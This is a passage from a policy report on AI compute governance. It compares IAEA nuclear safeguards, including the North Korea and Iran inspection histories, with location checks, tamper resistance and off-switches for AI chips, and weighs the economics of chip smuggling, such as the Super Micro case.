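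He could offer usage logs, but he controls the software that produces them. Electricity bills are harder to falsify because they come from another company, and they might show that a supposedly idle data centre had been running at full power. They wouldn't cover chips that had spent the month in another building. Without an independent record from that period, such as data from a power meter she had installed beforehand, the auditor could not reconstruct what the chips had done.

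## Who gains from cheating and who agrees to be monitored

Investigating a broken seal or a missing reply is much easier if the people under suspicion want to clear their names. A state under safeguards has agreed to inspections and usually wants the IAEA to report that nothing is missing, whereas a chip smuggler has made no such agreement and may do best by disappearing. The companies and governments involved also have their own interests. Nvidia earns money from selling the chips it is supposed to help track, and China suspects that those chips contain hidden controls.

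### What a state gains from a clean finding

Most states under safeguards accepted them when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised not to build nuclear weapons, and in return they expected access to civilian nuclear technology. Countries that sell reactors and fuel usually insist on safeguards, so a state that loses the IAEA's confidence may find both harder to buy. Its neighbours may also consider getting their own weapons.

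Under the treaty, safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, including material it produces itself, so the state can't escape inspection by changing suppliers. The state also can't disappear, so an inspector who finds a cut seal knows which government has to explain it.

A government planning to divert nuclear material secretly has to worry that inspectors will notice and that other states will act before it has a weapon. But the risk of detection deters a government only if it wants to keep the diversion secret and fears what other states might do. North Korea and Iran, for example, both removed monitoring equipment openly.

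### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and related plants at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed there to verify the freeze. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how this arrangement ended after a US report that North Korea also had a secret programme to enrich uranium.

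On 12 December 2002 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and said it might remove them itself if the agency was slow. On 21 December it cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut the seals at a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained plutonium. By 24 December it had removed the seals at the plant that could extract the plutonium. A few days later it ordered the inspectors to leave.

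North Korea argued that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States. The IAEA replied that its separate safeguards agreement with North Korea still applied and sent a list of the equipment that had to stay, but North Korea ignored the list.

The IAEA recounts that officials covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while the inspectors watched. Nobody tried to make the equipment produce a false record. The inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras.

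This warning came very fast. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and here it had nine days' notice before North Korea cut the first seal. Governments then had several years to respond. PBS (2003) reported that the head of the IAEA threatened to take the case to the UN Security Council, which could have led to sanctions. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

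North Korea later agreed to dismantle its programme, and in 2007 the IAEA confirmed that the Yongbyon reactor had shut down. On 14 April 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors for the second time, after a Security Council statement condemned a rocket launch (UN News, *UN nuclear inspectors leave DPR Korea*, 2009). The inspectors removed their seals and switched off their cameras on 15 April, and left on 16 April (IAEA, 2009). In March 2026 the United States, Japan and South Korea said that the reactor was still operating and the nuclear programme was still growing (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *Trilateral Statement*, 2026).

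### Iran since 2022

Under a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. It stopped applying these extra measures in February 2021, but let the IAEA keep its cameras running and service them every three months. The recordings stayed in Iran under seal, and the IAEA could examine them only if the deal resumed.

In June 2022 the IAEA's Board censured Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran then told the agency to remove equipment that Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement did not require, including 27 cameras, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Iran left the required equipment in place. The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, as saying that more than 40 cameras would remain.

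Some of the removed cameras covered workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can reweigh the uranium in a known storeroom, but they can't count centrifuges that Iran may have built after the cameras were removed and put somewhere else. Grossi said that after three or four weeks without cameras, the agency could no longer establish an accurate starting point for a renewed deal.

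The IAEA lost sight of Iran's main uranium stockpile in a different way. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

Some inspections resumed. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against the country. By late February 2026 Iran had nonetheless let inspectors into every undamaged site that held nuclear material, but into none of the bombed sites, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped once more.

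In June 2026 Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, but Tehran said this would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By 19 November Iran still had not let them in. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

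The IAEA knows quite precisely how much enriched uranium it has lost sight of. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this. If it was all at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Satellite pictures have shown vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of it, but they can't show what the vehicles carried.

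The agency has even less information about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

In both countries, monitoring equipment gave other governments good information until the inspected state stopped cooperating, but it couldn't make the state keep cooperating. Iran says that the attacks and the threat of more have made normal inspections incompatible with its security. The IAEA replies that Iran's obligations don't depend on the threats ending. Whoever is right about the law, a government that expects more bombing has a reason not to tell anyone where its uranium is.

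### The Super Micro case

Chip smugglers have much less to lose from a failed check, and the potential profits are large. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the charges concern at least $2.5 billion worth of AI technology, including servers with Nvidia chips, that allegedly went to China. That is more than five times the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for all of BIS for 2027. At $30,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy at most about 83,000 chips, since part of a server's price covers other components.

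One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* describes him as a third-party consultant, so the alleged scheme reached beyond the company's own staff. Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

In August Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide illegal exports of AI servers. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

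US prosecutors also say that the Super Micro group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Checking identity keys would expose such fakes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If half the servers at a site that size were fake, an inspector who checked the chips' keys in ten randomly chosen servers would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one fake.

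The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would sometimes allow reliance on company statements alone. The charges against people linked to an American company are also a reason not to do this.

### Why a smuggler is harder to deter

Suppose a smuggler gains G if the scheme succeeds and loses L if the authorities catch him, and that the chance of his being caught is p. On average, smuggling pays if:

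(1 − p) × G > p × L

The chance p depends on the authorities noticing that the chips are gone and then finding and punishing the person responsible. A location check mainly helps them notice.

The next table assumes that a smuggler would make $250 million, a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, and that location checks would raise the chance of noticing the loss from 25% to 90%. The "insider" works for an American company, and the "shell company" is a foreign firm that exists mainly on paper. The chances of punishing each are guesses.

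| Smuggler | Chance of noticing the loss | Chance of then punishing the smuggler | Overall chance | Penalty needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, no location checks | 25% | 80% | 20% | $1 billion |
| Insider, location checks | 90% | 80% | 72% | $97 million |
| Shell company, no location checks | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | $9.75 billion |
| Shell company, location checks | 90% | 10% | 9% | $2.5 billion |

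Few people have $97 million to lose, but many would consider years in prison at least as bad as losing that much, so location checks could deter many insiders. They would do little to deter the owner of a shell company, who can close it and open another under a new name.

Unlike a shell company, the government of a state suspected of diverting plutonium is easy to find, but other states may be unable or unwilling to impose a penalty large enough to change its mind.

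Location checks could still reduce smuggling even if they deterred no one, because large schemes need many shipments. If a smuggler planned 25 shipments of $100 million each and the chips in the first failed their checks within a week, the exporter could refuse to send the other 24. The smuggler would keep the profit from the first shipment but lose the chance to profit from the rest.

Many chip buyers also have a reputation to protect. A large data centre in Singapore has a fixed address and will want newer chips in two or three years, so its owner has good reason to answer BIS's questions, much as a state has reason to answer the IAEA's. Audits and timed replies suit these buyers best, but they are also the buyers least likely to smuggle.

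### Nvidia's interests

Nvidia is the company best placed to check its own chips, because it designs them, certifies their keys and runs the monitoring software. But it also sells the chips, whereas the IAEA doesn't sell uranium. Nvidia normally gets paid when it first sells a chip, whether or not somebody later smuggles the chip into China.

Nvidia does have reasons to stop smuggling, because a scandal can damage its business and may prompt Congress to pass stricter laws. Super Micro's share price fell 20% the day after prosecutors announced the charges. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the latest interest in export controls partly to national security concerns about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

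These interests conflict, so BIS has a reason to check a sample of Nvidia's results itself, especially for the largest customers.

### The buyer's alternatives

Safeguards apply to a state's uranium regardless of who supplied it, but American rules cover only chips with some American connection. A Chinese company that doesn't want to be monitored can buy chips from a Chinese designer such as Huawei, or rent computing power abroad within the limits of American rules. It may also be able to buy some Nvidia chips legally, since Faisal reports that Washington still allows H200 sales to China case by case.

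Each new check makes these alternatives slightly more attractive. If a Chinese chip did 20% less work for the same price, a buyer might still prefer it to an American chip that could stop working during a political crisis. China's government has a reason to encourage that choice, because domestic sales help pay for better Chinese chips.

The scale of smuggling suggests that Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute for American ones. Buyers have gone to great trouble and expense to get hundreds of thousands of restricted American chips. They would probably accept a simple location check if it came with a legal supply, though they might not accept a remote off-switch.

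### The dispute over backdoors

After the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 chip in July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that officials worried about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress.

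Nvidia replied publicly in English and Chinese. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, denied that Nvidia's GPUs had any of these and argued that they never should. He argued that a kill switch the American government could use would also attract hackers and would be a permanent flaw that the owner couldn't remove.

Reber's main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It was supposed to protect people's communications while letting the government decrypt them with keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and people were less willing to trust it because the government could gain access.

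This argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against timed replies, which give the verifier no control over the chip. The owner can also see and block the messages, although blocking them would look suspicious.

However, a buyer in Beijing can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the matter, because a company that had installed a backdoor would deny it too. Someone could test a chip for years without finding a function that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal.

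Reber contrasted kill switches with optional software that customers install knowingly. Foreign companies that rent out Nvidia's chips will know that its Fleet Intelligence software is installed, but they will have to accept it to keep buying from Nvidia. That is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who were suspicious in 2025.

### Why states accept the IAEA's equipment

A state that lets IAEA cameras into its nuclear plants might also worry about spying, and the IAEA has several ways to ease that worry. It has independent specialists look for weaknesses in its equipment, so neither the agency nor the state has to rely only on the designer's word. It sometimes shares cameras with national or regional authorities, who can check for themselves that the images are genuine. Safeguards agreements also require the agency to protect commercial secrets, and they let a state object to a particular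 inspector.

The equipment doesn't have to come from a neutral country. Sandia, which designs seals, is an American government laboratory. It matters more that an international agency chooses the equipment, controls it and uses the results. A state that objects to a camera can argue with an organisation it probably belongs to, whereas a Chinese data centre that objected to Nvidia's firmware would be arguing with an American company that has to obey American law.

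A hidden fault in a camera would also do less damage than one in an AI chip. Either device could reveal secrets if compromised, but the power station would keep running without the camera. A compromised chip could stop working, and replacing 100,000 chips would cost billions of dollars.

Two rival states could store chip usage records the way Iran and the IAEA stored recordings in 2021. The records would stay in the chip owner's country under a joint seal, and the other state could read them only under agreed conditions. This would protect secrets and make it difficult for the owner to change the records unnoticed.

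The Iranian example also shows two weaknesses in this arrangement. An incident at one workshop in June 2021 damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data. When Iran removed the extra equipment a year later, Grossi said it was unclear what would happen to the recordings Iran still held. Keeping copies in two places would reduce the first risk, but only continued cooperation would address the second.

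States might also fear that monitoring would help an enemy choose targets by producing a complete list of data centres and the number of chips in each. Governments may take this danger more seriously after the strikes on Iran. They could agree to report regional totals and reveal exact addresses only when an inspector picked a site to visit, but this would make it harder for the inspector to check that the list was complete.

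### Hardware that both sides inspect

Most of these objections apply to American export controls, which foreign buyers did not negotiate. The objections would be weaker under an agreement that both sides wanted. The flexHEG enclosures described earlier are proposed mainly for such agreements. If the United States and China both wanted to limit the training of dangerous AI models, each would want proof that the other was complying. Each would also have a reason to make its own reports convincing, because the other side might otherwise stop complying.

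Such an agreement could cover Chinese chips as well as American ones, so buyers couldn't avoid the checks by changing suppliers. Engineers from both countries could examine the hardware and firmware designs. If 10,000 chips stopped responding, the government that had declared them would have to explain why, just as it would have to explain a cut seal.

The two sides would still need to confirm that the finished chips matched the design they had approved. Each could pick chips at random and take them apart. If 1% of the chips contained a hidden change, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A kill switch in only 1% of the chips wouldn't give an attacker much power, so sampling should work fairly well against large-scale sabotage, provided that engineers can recognise the change. That may be difficult in a chip with billions of transistors.

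Withdrawal is a bigger problem, because the country that owns the chips could change its mind, as North Korea did. A training run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The other side would therefore have about a month to respond, similar to the IAEA's one-month detection goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

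The IAEA's seals and cameras can only give a warning, but a flexHEG could also disable a chip that missed its updates. With a three-month deadline for updates, however, the 100,000 chips in this example could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations before the deadline passed, so enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ would require a much shorter one.

The two governments would also have to decide who approves the updates. If the owner's government could approve them alone, it could withdraw from the agreement and keep its chips running. If both had to approve them, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing, which is the kind of power that worried China in 2025. The governments might instead give approval keys to five neutral countries and require any three to agree. Neither side could then stop the updates alone, but both would have to trust at least three of the five to keep approving them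 during a crisis.

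## Physical possession of the monitored device

AI chips would be harder to protect than IAEA seals because a smuggler can practise defeating the checks on identical chips, and no inspector may ever see the one he has altered. The owner of a chip can also work on it privately in his own building, but this matters less, since staff at nuclear plants spend months at a time near IAEA seals too.

### Nuclear operators and chip owners compared

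Someone who tampers with an IAEA seal has to make it look untouched before the next inspection. According to the IAEA handbook, inspectors detached and verified 19,662 seals in 2009 and checked another 8,532 in place. They therefore took away about 70% of the seals they verified, along with any traces of tampering.

A data centre that expects audits is in a similar position. But no American auditor will inspect a chip that has been smuggled to China, so the smuggler does not need to hide damage to its casing.

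Someone who diverts nuclear material and perfectly forges the seals or camera records might still be caught, because inspectors can measure the material again. An auditor can re-examine an AI chip but cannot go back and check the computing it did last month.

Nuclear material can be dangerous to handle, especially spent fuel, though fresh low-enriched fuel is much less hazardous. A smuggler can carry an AI chip in a rucksack, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the chip emits nothing a detector could pick up, whereas radiation can reveal nuclear material at a border.

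A chip's owner can also buy more chips to practise tampering on. Ruining one loses the owner only its price, and a chip that has already failed would cost less. A nuclear operator can study the design of a seal and perhaps build copies, but the seal on the operator's drum has unique marks, and the operator has to explain any damage to it.

GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) reports that independent repair shops in China salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify parts by hand. This ordinary repair work shows that skilled people can handle these chips for as long as they need, but it isn't evidence that anyone there has defeated a security feature.

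The last difference is that an attack on one chip is more likely to work on others than an attack on one seal. A thief who has learned to forge one seal still has to reproduce different marks on the next. Chips of the same model have the same circuits and often the same firmware, so a flaw in one may be present in all of them.

| Condition | Nuclear operator with a sealed drum | Data centre that expects audits | Smuggler with a chip in China |
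|---|---|---|---|
| Will an inspector return? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can she check the protected thing again? | Usually, by measuring it | The chip, but not its past computing | No |
| Is it dangerous to handle? | Often | No | No |
| Can he practise on identical devices? | On the design, but not on the same marks | Yes | Yes |
| Does one success spread? | The skill does, but the forged marks don't | It may, if chips share a key or a flaw | It may, if chips share a key or a flaw |

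Regular location checks would give a chip owner a deadline similar to the nuclear operator's. If a chip had to reply every day, the owner couldn't keep it in a workshop for a week without having to explain the missed replies. But the owner could tamper with the chip before first installing it, while it was supposedly in transit or in a warehouse. The crate seal suggested earlier would help detect this.

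### Evidence from tests

Tests have found weaknesses in widely used seals. Researchers with physical access have also broken the protections of commercial secure processors.

Smartt and Gastelum warned in 2015 that newly available technologies could help people attack both seals and enclosures, leaving inspectors at a disadvantage. CNAS (2024) explains that companies don't typically design commercial processors to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the hardware.

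According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs (2024)*, users have dealt with this problem by relying on cloud companies to guard the machines that contain trusted execution environments, the protected areas described earlier. That works when the user can trust the cloud company. Under export controls or a treaty, the company guarding the machine may be the one under suspicion.

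Defeating a seal in a test doesn't mean that a cheat would succeed in the field. Testers can usually ruin several samples before they succeed, but a nuclear operator has to succeed with the one seal on his drum. The difference is smaller for chips, because a cheat can ruin several samples too.

There is less evidence about AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on protecting hardware concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, and that nobody has extensively tested existing methods on the high-performance chips used to train AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both tamper-resistant hardware and the verification of chip location as unsolved problems.

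### The cost per chip

O'Gara and colleagues call a device "tamper-proof" if none of the relevant attackers has the ability and the budget to defeat it, and "tamper-resistant" if defeating it costs too much for some of them but not all. Someone judging a protection therefore needs to know what it would cost to defeat.

*The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features (2021)*, which deals with smart cards, notes that attacking hardware usually takes more knowledge and equipment than attacking software, and that the reward may not justify the expense. For AI chips, whether it does depends heavily on how many chips the attacker wants to use.

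Suppose it costs F to work out how to defeat a protection, and then c to do it to each chip. For n chips:

cost per chip = F ÷ n + c

If F is $10 million and the attacker has 10,000 chips, working out the method costs $1,000 per chip. If c is also $1,000, the total is $2,000 per chip.

The next table applies the same two assumed costs to four realistic values of n from Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases.

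| Alleged case | Chips | Share of the $10 million per chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A college student | 6 | $1.67 million | $1.67 million |
| A merchant in Shenzhen | 60 | $167,000 | $168,000 |
| A broker | 2,400 | $4,200 | $5,200 |
| The Super Micro case | about 80,000 | $125 | $1,125 |

A high fixed cost would stop the student and the merchant but would hardly matter to the largest group. It might not stop the small dealers for long, because someone who had paid for the research could sell them the service. Spread over all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025, the $10 million would come to about $21 per chip, so only the cost of each separate attack, c, protects against smuggling on that scale.

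Changing the design at the factory could be cheaper still, because every chip would arrive with the flaw and c would be zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the more serious threat from a state, since altering thousands of finished chips individually is too expensive even for a very capable government.

The calculation is quite different for plutonium. In the earlier example, a thief had to empty four drums to get a significant quantity, so a fixed cost of $10 million would come to $2.5 million per seal, plus the work of forging each set of random marks. A government that wanted a nuclear weapon would gladly pay that, so the drums' protection depends on the chance that an inspector will notice the forgery or measure the contents.

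### How to make each attack more expensive

If every chip had the same private key, an attacker who extracted it once could use it for all of them, and c, the cost of compromising each additional chip, would be close to zero. Unique keys force the attacker to repeat the extraction on each chip. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have individual identities, so this part of the defence exists, but how much protection it gives depends on how expensive each extraction is.

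Keys held outside the chip also need to be split up, so that each covers only some of the chips. Petrie's proposal for an off-switch relies on an authority that signs licences for chips to run. If the authority used one signing key for a million chips, a thief who stole it could unlock them all. If it used a separate key for every 10,000 chips, a thief who stole one key could unlock only 1% of them.

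In Petrie's main design, the chip holds only the public key for checking these licences, so it contains no secret to steal. A chip that has to prove its identity or location, however, needs a private key to sign its replies, and someone could try to steal that key.

A tamper response raises c by making failure expensive. If half of all attempts trigger the response and ruin the chip, the attacker has to buy two chips for every one he can use. If the response erases only the keys, he may still be able to use the chip for computing.

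Firmware updates can force an attacker to repeat their work. Petrie and colleagues suggest updating flexHEGs every three months. If each update undid a $1,000 attack, keeping control of a chip for three years would cost the attacker about $12,000. If an update also patched the flaw the attack relied on, the attacker would have to find another and pay the fixed cost again.

Firmware updates, however, can't repair a mistake in the chip's circuits or take back a key that someone has already copied. The owner can also refuse to install them without consequence, unless the chip then stops working or the verifier treats old firmware as a failed check.

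New chip models should have a similar effect over a longer period. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies may upgrade about every two years, and attackers would have to start again if the designers had fixed the known weaknesses. Using several different designs at once would limit the damage from any one flaw. But the equipment for attacking hardware is getting cheaper, so a chip that is expensive to attack when new may become less so as it ages.

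### What smugglers can afford

Chip prices in China give an idea of how much a smuggler could spend on defeating a protection. A server with eight of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips cost about $1 million there in April 2026, compared with $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*. The difference is about $56,000 per chip, so spending $2,000 per chip to defeat a protection would use up less than 4% of it.

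The difference has since grown. In June, *Five year old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China* (Tom's Hardware) put the price of Nvidia's own B300 server above $1.1 million in China and at nearly $400,000 in the United States, a gap of at least $87,500 per chip. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. At the top asking price, the gap is roughly $350,000 per chip.

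This money also has to cover transport, false paperwork, several middlemen and the risk of arrest, and the buyer gets no support from Nvidia. The amount left for defeating a security feature could be much smaller.

The premium also depends on how well enforcement works. In late 2025 a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) in China and around $500,000 in the United States, a premium of only about $9,000 per chip. The Standard's sources attributed much of the later rise to the crackdown on smuggling, including the March prosecution in the Super Micro case.

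A protection that cost $20,000 per chip to defeat would therefore have exceeded the smugglers' premium in late 2025, but only used up about a third of it in April. The protection would still be useful, because smugglers would pass some of the cost on to buyers, and fewer buyers could pay. Some Chinese companies were already giving up on buying at $1 million per server and looking at rentals.

The same prices show how reliable a tamper response needs to be. If each failed attempt ruins a chip and there are no other costs, a smuggler breaks even when:

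share of attempts that succeed = American price ÷ Chinese price

In April he needed about 55% of his attempts to work. At November's top prices, 17% to 20% would have been enough.

These sums apply only if the smuggler needs to defeat the protection. A chip that fails a location check still computes, so a smuggler willing to cut contact with the exporter can leave it disconnected. He would pay to fake the replies only if he wanted the exporter to keep selling to him. He would, however, have to defeat an off-switch before he could use or sell the chip.

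### Why export enforcement can accept weaker protection

Supporters of location checks can accept that a determined attacker will sometimes succeed, because even a breakable check can make smuggling more expensive and give BIS leads to investigate.

One lead may also expose much more than one chip. Epoch AI notes that when the authorities catch a repeat offender, they can also learn about his earlier deals. A smuggler who deals in more chips can spread his fixed costs, but he has more chances to make a mistake, and any one chip could expose him. If he dealt in 10,000 chips and each had a 0.1% chance of exposing him, about ten would do so.

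This argument is weaker if honest chips fail often. With the 2% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, 200 of every 10,000 honest chips would fail a check, and ten more failures would not stand out. The leads would have to come from something hard to explain innocently, such as responses signed with one chip's key coming from two distant places on the same afternoon.

This argument is a good defence of using timed replies for export enforcement, since they are cheap and leave the chip running. It would be a poor defence of a remote off-switch, which could harm honest owners if it failed and would do little against smugglers if they could defeat it for less than the smuggling premium.

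### Why a treaty needs more

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a treaty between rival states would have to work even if one of them was determined to hide a violation. A state can also fund an attack without needing to profit from it.

Petrie's off-switch is meant to protect groups of at least 10,000 chips from a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. For a group of 10,000, that budget comes to $100,000 per chip. This is more than the premium on a smuggled B300 in April, so a protection that cost that much to defeat would have stopped most smugglers then.

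At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. A government might accept a cost of $1 billion if it believed the resulting model would give it a military advantage. Petrie treats an open attack by a state as a harder case than the secret $1 billion project.

Because cost alone won't deter every state, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for the IAEA's standard, under which an attack has to leave evidence that someone can find later. For commercial companies and criminal groups, it is enough that cheating costs more than obeying the rules. The IAEA's standard seems right for a treaty whose members still admit inspectors, but if a member expels them, nobody is left to find the evidence.

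*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that states could probably get around both the chips' security features and external monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. It therefore also recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which don't depend on chip security.

These methods would be especially useful against a physical attack on many chips. If a technician could alter one chip a day, altering 10,000 would take 40 people a working year, and any of them might reveal it. But a government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the other side couldn't count on any of them coming forward.

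### Which protection for which purpose

CNAS distinguishes three situations by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. In a "minimally adversarial" context, attackers will spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" one, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an "openly adversarial" one, they will spend a great deal and do not mind being discovered.

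The table applies these categories to the uses discussed so far.

| Purpose | Type of adversary | Protection required |
|---|---|---|
| Finding careless or occasional resellers | Minimally adversarial | Unique keys, signed firmware and good sales records |
| Exposing organised smugglers who want to keep buying | Covertly adversarial | Tamper resistance that costs more to defeat than the smuggler can earn, plus surprise audits |
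| Verifying a treaty while inspectors have access | Covertly adversarial, with a state's budget | Tamper evidence that a state can't remove, plus independent sensors |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Openly adversarial, with a smuggler's budget | A tamper response that disables the chip and costs more to defeat than the chip's premium |
| Enforcing a treaty after a state expels inspectors | Openly adversarial, with a state's budget | A tamper response that disables the chip before even a state can get around it |

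Much of the technology for the first purpose is already in Nvidia's newer chips. The second purpose requires better evidence of what an attack would cost. Independent testers could provide it by trying to defeat the protections and publishing the cost but not the method. The treaty uses require hardware that isn't finished yet.

People who hold smuggled chips in China have little reason to hide, which makes the chips harder to disable. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal inside China, and Ferreira found servers openly for sale. A dealer in Singapore has to worry that a damaged enclosure will expose him, but a buyer in Shenzhen loses nothing by breaking one open unless the chip stops working.
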